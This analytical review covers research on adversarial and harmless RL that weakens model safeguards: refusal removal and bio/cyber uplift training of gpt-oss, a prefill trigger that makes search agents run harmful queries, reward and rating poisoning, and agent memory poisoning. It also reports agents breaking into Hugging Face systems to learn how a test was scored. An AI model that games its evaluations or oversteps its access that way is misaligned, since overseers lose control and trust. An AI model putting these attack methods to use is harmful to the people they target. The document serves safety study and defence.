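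Giving tools to an untrained model mostly improved its accuracy, although Li, Jia and colleagues conclude that it did the opposite. Accuracy within 25 km rose from 32.3% to 36.0%, and accuracy fell only at the 750 km mark, from 62.6% to 60.9%. The untrained model was bad at weighing the evidence it found. In one case, an image search pointed clearly to Zuccotti Park in New York, but the untrained model rejected the result because the buildings looked more like Chicago. The trained model accepted it, identified a sculpture in the picture, and confirmed the location with a text search.

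Training helped less on a second set of photographs, which shows more everyday scenes and fewer landmarks. REVERSE placed 27.5% of these within 25 km, compared with 12.4% for the untrained model. G3, an older system that compares pictures with a database, placed 35.9%, so it would have worked better for someone trying to locate ordinary snapshots. Even an answer within 1 km leaves a large part of a town to search, although it would help a person like Ben, who already knows whom he is looking for.

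The evidence on questioning people is weaker. By the end of the conversations, RPS matched the case files more closely than all the alternatives Wang and colleagues tried. These included an unguided model, four fixed styles of questioning based on legal practice, and a model that wrote a new strategy before each turn. In more detailed cases, RPS started behind some of the alternatives and overtook them in later rounds. The model that wrote its own strategies did worse than the fixed styles, which suggests that much of the skill came from the lawyers' methods and that RL improved the choice of when to use each one. The simulated defendant was also easy to question because it was instructed to answer any direct question honestly. A real person can lie, become suspicious or end the conversation.

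De Lima and Yang trained their models only on transcripts. Their RL method gave more weight to questions that were followed by a lot of new information. They measured perplexity, which falls as a model assigns higher probability to the words the human interviewer used. On academic interviews, perplexity fell from 46.9 for the original Llama model to 12.5 after RL, but imitating the transcripts lowered it further, to 10.9. The RL model had learned to sound like an interviewer, but the reward for new information gave it no advantage over imitation on this measure.

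People who rated the questions preferred the model that had only received written instructions, giving it 4.17 out of 5 for effective probing, compared with 3.45 for the RL model and 3.71 for the human interviewers. De Lima and Yang think the raters favoured longer and more polished questions, and point out that the trained models came closer to how people really conduct interviews. Nobody answered the questions, so the experiment can't show whether this explanation is right, or whether training would help a system get more information from a person.

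### What training added to gpt-oss

OpenAI's study is the most direct test of hostile training in a dangerous field. After removing gpt-oss's refusals, Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as possible in biology. They let it browse the web while it worked, and they trained it on public and internal questions, including some about finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where it lagged furthest behind experts.

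OpenAI had judged o3, its closed model from 2025, to be below its "High" level of biological risk, which a model reaches if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experts rarely write down, and did worse on the other three. On four further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model that could use a browser but had no hostile training.

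Scores on many biology tests rose substantially during training, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the removal of refusals and to the browsing tool. One test asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about zero because it always refused, so the test could not measure what it knew. The trained model scored higher than the experts' baseline of roughly 20%, but most of that increase reflects a greater willingness to answer. Refusals had little effect on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and the model remained below the experts on that test even after training aimed at that skill.

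Training for network attacks added even less. Wallace and colleagues gave the model 264 capture-the-flag challenges to practise on, along with a command line and a web browser. Its score on a separate set of professional-level challenges rose slightly, possibly by chance. In simulated networks, where an attacker has to link many steps, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss succeeded without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help. The trained model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%.

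Most of the model's failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, and gave up too early on promising approaches. Repeated attempts could make up for some of this, and the researchers estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

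Whether training gave gpt-oss something it lacked therefore depends on whether willingness counts. It should count, because a capable model that refuses is of no use to Ben. But willingness is also the easiest thing to add, and Ben could often download a model that already has it. The evidence that hostile training adds skill is much weaker for gpt-oss than for REVERSE. This is unsurprising, because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive RL on many kinds of task, while REVERSE started from a small general-purpose model and trained it on one narrow skill, with answers that a program could check.

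The study's training data was fairly small and its tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. The researchers also gave no hostile training to the other open-weight models, so the comparison may overstate how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to them. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, so the company had an interest in the outcome, although it also had SecureBio's tests.

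### Whether filtering the training data leaves less to recover

If hostile training mainly exposes knowledge that a model already has, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the text that gpt-oss first learned from, and roughly halved several collections of biology-related data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. After they removed the refusals from both models, the two scored about the same on biology tests.

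Halving the data therefore made little difference. The researchers add that an attacker might not gain much by putting biology data back, although they also list the filtered documents as something that could increase capability further. The comparison is little evidence of what removing a subject altogether would do, because half of the biology texts is still a great many.

Casper and colleagues cite other experiments in which filtering worked better, greatly reducing what models knew about biological risks. They suspect that the results depend on how a developer filters the data. But Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge can persist after filtering in models trained on genetic sequences, and that common techniques can recover it. Although these models differ too much from gpt-oss to settle the question for language models,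 they show that filtering does not guarantee that a model lacks the knowledge.

### Stronger models since gpt-oss

Matching o3 was reassuring in 2025 because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the dangerous level, but o3 is no longer near the frontier. In April 2026, SecureBio ran the four tests it had used for gpt-oss on a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model. The model outscored every human expert who had taken the virology test, which no earlier OpenAI model had done. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If so, an open-weight model should match GPT-5.5 between October 2026 and April 2027.

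There is still little direct evidence about hostile training of these stronger open-weight models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes of a model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, with plans to publish its weights. It focuses on network attacks, so the question remains open for biology, where removing refusals had made the most difference to gpt-oss.

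The gpt-oss results may understate the risk from newer models. Removing refusals gives an attacker access to whatever the model can already do, so the same inexpensive step gives attackers more capability as models improve, even if hostile training adds no new skills. In the simulated networks, gpt-oss was held back by weaknesses such as poor use of time and tools, which developers also try to correct for ordinary customers. Wallace and colleagues expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach the "High" level.

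## Harmless training that weakens restraint

Ben may not have to train a model himself. A company with no bad intentions can take a model that refuses to help people like him, train it with RL to answer ordinary questions using a search engine, and end up with an agent that is more likely to search for harmful material than the original. An inspector reading the training questions would find nothing wrong with them.

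### What the reward pays for

Yang and colleagues trained models in much the same way as Search-R1, on the same two collections of ordinary questions. In one example, the question is who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where Martín Ramírez Pech's political party operates. The trained model searched for who Ramírez Pech is and what his party is, found that the party is Mexican, and then searched for who won the 2018 presidential election in Mexico. Both queries closely follow the wording of the question. Such queries usually work for innocent questions, so training makes them more likely. If the habit carries over to a question about laundering money, the model will search for how to launder money.

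To show restraint, the model must decline a request or search for something safer, and the reward gave no credit for either. A right answer in the required format, which included a search, earned 1. A wrong answer in that format earned 0.3 if the retrieved passages contained the right answer and 0.2 if they did not. A reply with neither an answer nor the right format earned 0. None of the questions called for a refusal, so training never reinforced refusing. The penalty for drifting from the starting model was as small as in Search-R1 and did little to preserve the model's habit of refusing.

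This reward more directly encourages searching than Search-R1's, which scored only the final answer. Some of Yang and colleagues' findings may therefore depend on their choice of reward.

### Refusals that survive and searches that do not

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. They used two RL algorithms, GRPO and PPO. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, while PPO trains an extra network to predict the reward and compares each attempt with that prediction. The models searched either a stored copy of Wikipedia or the live web through Google.

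The researchers drew 1,170 harmful requests from four public collections, on subjects such as cybercrime, social engineering and fake news. A separate language model judged how firmly each reply refused, how safe the whole reply was, and how safe each search query was. The scores run from 0 to 100, where higher means safer, and are not percentages of requests refused. Two people also rated a sample of 100 cases. Their scores rose and fell with the judge's but were consistently lower, so the published figures may slightly overstate how safely the models behaved.

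In ordinary use, RL seemed to do little damage. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's refusal score rose from 91.8 to 92.5 with the stored Wikipedia and fell modestly, from 95.8 to 91.1, with live search. The RL-trained model also kept a useful habit from its earlier training. When asked how to launder money, the original model would offer to explain the legal consequences instead, and the RL-trained model would search for them.

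However, models with high refusal scores still did a good deal of harmful searching. With live search, the trained Llama model scored 97.2 for refusal but only 37.5 for the safety of its queries, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 94.5 and 22.8. These models often declined a request in their replies but still sent queries that would help fulfill it. This might not matter much in a chatbot, where the user sees only the reply, but whoever runs an information-gathering agent can read the retrieved passages in its logs.

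The researchers then added a short piece of text that made the model start a search before it could refuse. Any user could type one version of this trigger. Another version requires control over the start of the model's reply, which anyone running an open-weight model has. The smaller Qwen model's query safety fell from 72.3 to 22.7, and Llama's fell from 37.5 to 11.4, drops of 69% and 70%. Refusal scores fell by up to 24%. Query safety also fell in the larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 51.0 to 31.5.

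In the money-laundering example, the original model responded to the trigger with one harmless search and stopped. The trained model ran three harmful searches, each about a different step of laundering. Openings that sounded agreeable but did not start a search had much less effect. Qwen's query safety stayed at 60 or above with them, so the early search seems to matter more than a general push towards compliance.

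Yang and colleagues present the drop of almost 70% as a comparison with the models before RL, but the figures compare each trained model with its own score without the trigger. The original models were also vulnerable to the trigger. In a later experiment they scored 37.0 (Qwen) and 22.5 (Llama) under it, about 14 and 11 points above the trained models' 22.7 and 11.4. The trigger therefore accounts for much of the drop, and RL for a smaller part. The direction of the RL effect is more certain than its size, because each configuration was trained only once but the trained models scored below the originals with both algorithms and in both model families.

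### The shift inside the model and a penalty against it

A language model represents the text it is processing as lists of numbers, called its internal state. Yang and colleagues recorded this state at the point where a query begins, averaged it separately over harmful and harmless queries, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, with harmful queries towards one end and harmless ones towards the other.

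They tested whether the direction affects behaviour by shifting the original models' internal states along it while the models were writing. Qwen's query safety under the trigger rose from 36.1 to 64.5 and Llama's from 27.6 to 54.5, often because the model added words such as "legal consequences" to its query. Over 200 steps of RL, accuracy on ordinary questions rose, query safety under the trigger fell, and the internal states ended up about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful end as in the original models.

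In Qwen, this direction is almost at right angles to the one that controls refusal. Training can therefore change what the model searches for while leaving its refusals nearly intact, which would explain how a model can firmly refuse a request and still run harmful searches in the same reply.

The researchers used the same measurement to build a remedy. They subtracted a penalty from the reward for each attempt:

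$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\max(0,\ \hat h\cdot\hat d).$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for a right answer, $\hat h$ is the internal state as a query begins, and $\hat d$ is the harmful direction, both scaled to length 1. The product $\hat h\cdot\hat d$ is positive when the state leans towards the harmful end, and $\lambda$, set to 16, controls the size of the penalty. A frozen copy of the original model computes $\hat h$ from the text, so the model being trained can reduce the penalty only by changing what it writes.

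Finding the direction took 600 harmful requests, but the training can use harmless questions alone, because about 10% of Qwen's queries on them and 14% of Llama's already leaned slightly the wrong way. The lean in these queries averaged about 0.04, so the penalty was 16 × 0.04 = 0.64, which cut the reward for a right answer from 1 to 0.36. The models adjusted quickly. About 65% of Qwen's queries drew a penalty in the first 25 steps, and fewer than 1% did by step 50. Calculating the penalty added 0.3% to the computing for each step, and accuracy on ordinary questions barely fell. A penalty on a random direction had no effect. Training on harmful requests alone, with the penalty and no reward for answers, made the model stop searching or send a meaningless placeholder as its query.

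Under the trigger, the remedied models scored 39.7 (Qwen) and 24.8 (Llama) for query safety, slightly above the 37.0 and 22.5 of the models before RL. The penalty undid the damage from RL, but the original level was low, and the remedied models still ran many harmful searches. The researchers tested the remedy with the same kind of trigger that had exposed the problem, so nobody knows how well it would work against an attacker who adapts to it. All the harmful requests were single sentences, and search was the only tool. A commercial product might have other safeguards that these experiments left out.

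### How much comes from the search engine

Giving a model a search engine can weaken its restraint even without further training. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on harmful requests, both answering from memory and working as search agents. It also tested some of the agents after RL on about 79,000 ordinary questions. A judge model marked each answer as harmful or safe. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, the shares of harmful answers were as follows:

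| Model | From memory | Search agent, no RL | After RL with PPO | After RL with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 31.3% | 52.7% | 63.5% | not tested |
| Qwen 7B | 14.3% | 27.3% | 36.3% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 8.8% | 7.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Mistral 8B | 1.9% | 11.2% | not tested | not tested |

Zhan and colleagues report that the rate of harmful answers rose to as much as twice the original when search was added, and to as much as three times after RL. The results vary more than these figures suggest. Mistral's rate rose nearly sixfold from a very low starting point, while the largest Qwen model's did not rise at all. On a set of requests disguised with role play and similar tricks, the two smaller Qwen models already gave harmful answers from memory more than 80% of the time, which left little room for search to raise the rate.

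Their explanation centres on what the search returns. One of their examples, how to track someone's location without consent, is close to what Ben might ask. A model answering from memory refuses. A search agent may look up court cases, perhaps to warn the user about the law, and then summarise the methods those cases describe. On the undisguised requests, at least, harmful answers were indeed rarest when an agent did not search and most common when it had sent an unsafe query. But this correlation could also have another cause, since a greater tendency to comply with a request would make a model more likely both to search for it and to answer it.

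In a further test, Zhan and colleagues removed unsafe documents from the search results of the PPO-trained 7-billion-parameter model, and its rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell only from 36.3% to 35.2%. Blocking unsafe queries lowered it to 31.1%. This suggests that harmful passages were not the main cause of the harmful answers, since an agent could give them even when everything it had retrieved was safe. However, the agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the live web might supply more dangerous passages.

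*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that refusals fell across five language models once the models could retrieve information, sometimes to the level of models whose refusals had been deliberately removed. It suggests that instructions to search, fetch and summarise direct a model towards finishing the task and away from judging whether it should, regardless of what the retrieved passages contain. Adding safety instructions helped only a little.

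Yang and colleagues' models had the same search tool and instructions before and after RL, so neither explanation accounts for their extra harmful searching under the trigger, which must come from the training. But training cannot explain the behavior of Zhan and colleagues' untrained agents. Probably, search access makes a model more likely to answer harmful requests, and RL then makes its queries more direct. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on StrongREJECT, search access raised the rate of harmful answers by 13 percentage points, and RL with PPO added 9.

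The two groups got conflicting results with GRPO. Yang and colleagues found that it damaged query safety more than PPO did, and they suspect this is because it gives equal credit to every word of a successful attempt, including a query copied from the question. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the GRPO-trained agent was less harmful than the agent with no RL. Zhan and colleagues had found GRPO unstable and held the model closer to its starting point, using a drift penalty coefficient of 0.05, fifty times the value Yang and colleagues used. They also measured harmful answers in ordinary use, whereas Yang and colleagues measured queries under a trigger. Either difference could explain the conflict, and no experiment has tested them separately.

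### Paying for restraint

Zhan and colleagues' remedy, also called SafeSearch, rewards restraint directly. They mixed about 12,000 harmful requests into the ordinary training questions. On these requests, a harmful answer subtracts 0.75 from the reward. A safe answer, which might explain the law or suggest a lawful alternative, adds between 0.5 and 2 if it is in the right format, depending on how helpful it is. Each unsafe search query subtracts up to 0.0175 and each safe one adds up to 0.005, with earlier queries counting slightly more.

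For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with PPO, harmful answers fell from 36.3% to 0.2% on StrongREJECT and from 87.3% to 1.9% on the disguised requests. Accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall. The harmful training requests came from the same collection as the disguised test requests, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement on the disguised requests, but not the improvement on StrongREJECT. The 3-billion-parameter model improved less and still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of the disguised requests.

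Much of the gain came with a fall in searching. The trained agent had searched on 68.6% of the StrongREJECT requests, and with SafeSearch it searched on 4.9%. Removing the small rewards and penalties for queries raised that to 27.9%, and the agent gave harmful answers to 5.8% of the requests. When training gave no credit for helpfulness, the agent stayed safe mostly by giving unhelpful replies.

SafeSearch needs harmful requests throughout training, and a judge to score the agent's answers and search queries. Yang and colleagues' penalty needs harmful requests only before training, to find the direction, and no judge during it. The two sets of results also cover different situations, because Zhan and colleagues did not force the SafeSearch agents to search before they could refuse. Developers can combine either approach with other changes to training.

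### Other kinds of harmless training

Yang and colleagues leave open whether the problem extends beyond search. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) suggests that it does, reporting a similar loss of restraint in several models and kinds of task after fine-tuning on agent data that looked harmless. Adding suitable words to the start of a model's reply made the model refuse again. Yang and colleagues' trigger had the opposite effect, which fits the idea that a refusal depends heavily on how the reply begins.

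*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about RL with rewards that a program can check, arguing from experiments and theory that it can improve reasoning without degrading safety. This may be compatible with the findings on search agents, whose refusals also looked sound until someone examined their queries. A model trained to reason does not necessarily produce queries to examine.

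### Information that nobody asked for

In all of these search experiments, a person made a harmful request and the agent was too willing to carry it out. A system that gathers information nobody requested is a different problem, because it could intrude on people even if no user made a harmful request.

A reward meant for a harmless task could in principle train a system to gather information for harmful ends. Suppose a user gives an agent a task it cannot complete, so honest work earns 0. Finding out how the scoring works, which the user never asked for, would give the agent a one-in-ten chance of a false pass worth 1. Looking therefore raises its expected reward by 0.1, minus any penalty for looking. If that penalty is less than 0.1, the agent does better to look.

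Something of this kind happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how a test was scored. Wijk and colleagues say that impossible tasks drove the agents to look for ways to cheat, but they did not investigate how the behaviour arose during training, so their report does not show that training caused it.

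Some experimental evidence suggests that harmless training can make unrequested actions more common, though this has not yet been shown for unrequested searching. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on harmless examples of tool use. In a test scenario where the model could leak information, it did so 15.5% of the time, up from 4.6% before the training. The training used imitation of written examples, not RL, and the model leaked information it already had. Separate tests for scheming found none.

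A direct test would give search agents harmless tasks and count how often they looked up private facts that could not affect the answer. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhan and colleagues measured this. Their remedies might also miss such lookups, because both work by recognising harmful requests or queries. An agent booking a flight could look up the customer's relatives with queries that seem ordinary.

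## Outsiders who corrupt the feedback

Someone who neither owns nor trains an agent can also cause it to learn to pry. RL systems learn from the rewards and observations they receive, many of which come from strangers. Corrupting these so that a system learns what an attacker wants is called feedback poisoning. A chatbot's users can give dishonest ratings, and a website's owner can change what a search agent reads there. An intruder on the developer's computers could alter the recorded rewards directly, which would give the most control but is much harder.

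### How dishonest ratings could teach an assistant to pry

A hypothetical assistant learns from ratings between 0 and 1. It can answer a request immediately, which users rate at 0.8 on average. It can also ask an unnecessary personal question first, such as who else lives in the user's home, which they rate at 0.5. If the ratings are honest, the assistant learns to answer immediately.

Now suppose that attackers supply a share $f$ of the ratings for each response, always giving the question 1 and the plain answer 0. The averages become

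$$\text{question: } 0.5(1-f)+f = 0.5+0.5f, \qquad \text{plain answer: } 0.8(1-f) = 0.8-0.8f.$$

The two responses score equally when $1.3f = 0.3$, or $f \approx 0.23$, and above that share the assistant learns to ask. If each response has 1,000 honest ratings, adding 300 hostile ratings to each produces a tie, and with one more hostile rating of each, the assistant learns to ask.

More generally, if honest users' ratings of the two responses differ by $g$, attackers must supply a share $g/(1+g)$ of all ratings to offset the difference. If $g$ is 0.05, slightly less than 5% is enough. Attackers therefore have the most influence over intrusions that users barely mind.

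The calculation assumes that the assistant ends up favouring the response with the higher average, that every rating counts equally, and that honest users don't change how they rate. It also assumes that the assistant tries both responses often enough to collect ratings, and that the attackers can rate both. If the attackers could rate only the question, they would have to supply more than 60% of its ratings to lift its average above 0.8.

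Limiting each account's influence can reverse the result. Suppose the 1,000 honest ratings of each response come from 1,000 people, and ten hostile accounts each rate every response 40 times. The attackers then supply 400 of the 1,400 ratings, about 29%, and the question scores higher than the plain answer, 0.64 to 0.57. If the developer counts only one rating per account for each response, the attackers' share drops to about 1%, and the plain answer scores higher, 0.79 to 0.50.

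The attackers would now need more than 300 accounts, so the limit works only if the developer can stop people from opening accounts in bulk. The limit also gives less protection on unusual subjects. If the assistant learns separately how to handle requests about one small town, and only 20 honest people have rated its answers, seven hostile accounts are enough.

### What an attacker can teach

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) works out what an attacker with much more control could achieve. It describes an environment $M$ by its states, the actions available in each, the reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the probability of each next state after that action. The attacker chooses a target policy $\pi_\dagger$, which assigns an action to every state, then changes either the rewards or the probabilities during training.

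The learner tries to get the highest average reward over the long run, written $\rho$. Teaching the target policy means changing the environment to a poisoned version $\widehat M$ in which that policy beats every other by at least a margin $\epsilon$:

$$\rho(\pi_\dagger,\widehat M)\;\ge\;\rho(\pi,\widehat M)+\epsilon \quad \text{for every } \pi\neq\pi_\dagger.$$

When an outsider corrupts the rewards, a capable learner adopts the outsider's target policy because that policy is the best one for the rewards the learner receives. A better learning algorithm would not prevent this, since it would find the target policy sooner.

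Rakhsha and colleagues prove that an attacker who can change the rewards freely can teach any target policy. Changing only the transitions, meaning which state follows each action, is less reliable. If every action earns the same reward everywhere, for example, changing where actions lead has no effect on how much reward the learner gets. Their proof guarantees that changing transitions works when the target action's advantage in immediate reward or future prospects is large enough to offset its initial disadvantage. In a simulation with four states, changing the rewards was always possible, but changing the transitions became impossible once they required a margin above 0.85. They suggest that changing transitions is the more natural attack on conversational agents, whose state is the conversation so far.

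The size of the changes depends on how bad the target policy was to begin with. For each state $s$ and each action $a$ that the target policy would not take there, define

$$\chi(s,a)=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\rho(\pi_\dagger\{s;a\})-\rho(\pi_\dagger)+\epsilon}{\mu(s)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}$ is the target policy with that one action swapped in, and both averages use the original rewards. The top of the fraction is what the learner would gain from the swap, plus the margin. The bottom, $\mu(s)$, is the share of time it would then spend in that state. If the attacker keeps the largest single change to any reward as small as possible, its size satisfies

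$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\max\chi\;\le\;\max|\widehat R-R|\;\le\;\max\chi,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the smallest overlap between the next states that any two choices can lead to.

The assistant has only one state, so $\mu$ and $\alpha$ both equal 1. With a margin of 0.1, $\chi$ is 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4, and the largest change the attacker must make to either reward is between 0.2 and 0.4. A change of 0.2 is enough, because the attacker can raise the question's reward from 0.5 to 0.7 and lower the plain answer's from 0.8 to 0.6.

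An attacker who interferes while the system learns can make smaller changes on average over time by leaving the reward for asking the question alone and subtracting 0.4 whenever the assistant answers at once. As the assistant learns to ask, there are fewer rewards to change. Suppose it answers at once 100 times in the first 1,000 conversations and 150 times in the first 10,000. The average change per conversation falls from 0.04 to 0.006. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that this average tends towards zero for any learner whose total shortfall in reward grows more slowly than the number of steps. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) report in a longer version of the work, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, that changing rewards and transitions together further reduces the amount of change an attack needs.

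However, this attacker intercepts the rewards passing from the environment to the learner and can change any of them, whereas a dishonest user only adds one rating to many others. The theorem therefore shows what someone who has broken into the training system could do, which is more than a group of users could.

### How much the attacker must know

The 2020 proofs also assume that the attacker knows every reward and transition probability in the original environment, though not the learning algorithm. Nobody has that information about a search engine or a chatbot's users.

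*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), drops this assumption. It considers an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the environment or the learners, and who meets the learners one after another. The attacker first gives some of them random rewards, which makes them try everything, and watches what happens. The attacker uses these observations to work out which environments are plausible, then changes the remaining learners' rewards in a way that would work in all of them. With enough learners, the attack is nearly as efficient on average as one by an attacker who knew everything from the start. An attacker who had already watched many learners behave naturally could skip the first stage.

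*Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) describes an attacker who alters both the rewards and the next states that the learner records. The attacker has to know which states can follow each action, but not how likely each one is. Li, Zhang and Wu tested the method in a maze.

These results show that an attacker's lack of knowledge is a weak defence, but both attackers can intercept everything the learner receives. For an outsider who has not broken in, lack of access is therefore a bigger obstacle than lack of knowledge. The environments also have a limited number of states, while the number of possible conversations with a language model is practically unlimited.

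Some companies sell a form of this access called reinforcement learning as a service, in which the customer supplies the environment and the reward, and the company trains the model. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a customer could use such a service to completely undo a model's safety training for as little as $20. Since the model is for the customer's own use, this is closer to what Ben did than to poisoning somebody else's assistant. The risk gives these companies a reason to vet the environments they accept.

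### Experiments with user ratings

Language models offer a more realistic test of what ordinary users could do, because developers periodically retrain them on users' ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can only write prompts and vote replies up or down. The model writes every reply, so the attacker must first get it to produce the unwanted content some of the time, then upvote those replies.

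The researchers trained Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a mix of ordinary feedback and simulated hostile votes. They mainly used KTO, a method that makes upvoted replies more likely and downvoted ones less likely. With 2,000 training examples, of which 10% were hostile, the model learned to accept a false claim about an invented animal called a wag. Given a choice between the false claim and the truth, it picked the false claim 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the kind of prompt the attacker had used. In a test with false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%.

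The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them hostile, it went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. With 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, it gave the false content in 16% of replies. Insecure programming was easier to teach, appearing in 60% of the programs the model wrote after the standard attack. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to overturn facts it has learned. If they are right, a habit of asking personal questions might be fairly easy to teach, since language models can already ask them.

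They also repeated the attack with DPO, which learns from pairs of replies in which one is preferred. They describe the results as comparable, but the reported rates were only 11% on the two-way choice and 5% in open answers. The attack's strength seems to depend heavily on the training method.

The number of hostile votes mattered more than their share. A hundred of them still produced a success rate of 73% on the financial news after the researchers added 10,000 ordinary examples. Only the share counts in the worked example because the honest users there rate the same two responses as the attackers, whereas most of the 10,000 ordinary examples had nothing to do with the stock market. Hillel and colleagues suggest that unrelated feedback does little to cancel votes that all push in one direction. A popular service with millions of ratings may therefore still be vulnerable if few of them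 concern the behaviour under attack.

Other results vary widely. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% of the preference pairs taught models to express hostility to AI when the subject came up. On new prompts, this worked 30% of the time for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model, although both had learned to prefer the hostile reply on nearly all the poisoned pairs. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), a small model that answers questions about images was trained with 8% of the data poisoned, and it gave the attacker's chosen answer in about 67% to 98% of cases, depending on the task. These attackers could create training pairs, which ordinary users can't do.

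None of these rating experiments trained a model to gather information for harmful ends. The models learned false facts, insecure programming, unwanted opinions and wrong answers. The insecure programs come closest, because they don't check whether a website is genuine. An eavesdropper could exploit this to intercept private data, but the model itself would not be collecting it.

### Agents that learn from their own notes

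Many agents keep notes on past tasks, which an attacker can poison instead of the ratings. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), the attacker plants false material in a result that a tool returns to the agent. The agent's memory system may store it when the session ends and retrieve it in later sessions, with no further action by the attacker. *MemPoison* (2026) examines a similar attack through seemingly harmless conversations, and whether planted material can survive when the memory system keeps only selected parts.

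Search agents are particularly exposed because they read pages that anyone can write. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes earlier research, called Zombie Agents, in which malicious web pages led search agents to store instructions that later changed their behaviour. The attacker doesn't need an account with the service or access to its training.

Stored material can mislead an agent even when it is true. *OEP* (2026) shows that agents tend to copy a method that worked before when a new request looks similar, and that an attacker can exploit this with experiences that are correct in their original context but misleading elsewhere. For example, an assistant might need a customer's home address to trace a lost parcel, and accurately record that asking for it solved the problem. If it then asked everyone with a complaint for their address, it would be collecting personal information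 it didn't need.

*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security system that observes a real attack, writes itself a rule to prevent another, and then blocks so much that it causes a lasting loss of service. The attacker doesn't write the harmful rule, and the harm doesn't come from collecting information.

An attacker could plant a note with instructions to look up facts about someone, so these attacks could lead an agent to gather information for harmful ends more directly than dishonest ratings could. This is an inference from how the agents work, and none of these results demonstrates it.

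### Learning after release, and the case of Tay

Dishonest ratings can change a system only if its owner trains it on them. A model with fixed parameters is unaffected until its next update, and an owner who updates it in batches has time to examine the ratings and test the new version before releasing it. If the system learns continuously, the owner doesn't have that time. Whittlestone and colleagues warned that such a system might change too quickly for people to oversee, and that existing proposals on ethics and governance had not dealt with the problem.

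The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within 16 hours because it was posting racist and offensive messages. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologized and blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who had exploited a vulnerability. Li, Zhang and Wu cite Tay as a striking example of how attackers can poison a learning system.

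Tay is weaker evidence than this suggests. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016), Microsoft did not disclose the exact nature of the flaw. Some of the messages reportedly came from users asking Tay to repeat what they had written, which requires no learning. Tay generated others itself, but Microsoft has not publicly explained how Tay learned, so outsiders cannot tell whether users had changed its parameters, filled its memory, or only influenced the current conversation. Tay shows that strangers will organise to corrupt a public chatbot within hours, but it gives no evidence that they could teach one to gather information.

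### Whether the owner would notice

In the ratings example, the attackers leave a visible pattern, because their accounts always give 1 where most people give less and 0 where most people give more. The intrusive question would also annoy honest users. If the attackers supply 25% of the ratings, the assistant switches to asking it, and its average rating falls from 0.8 before the attack to about 0.63. The owner would see from this drop that something was wrong, even without identifying any attackers.

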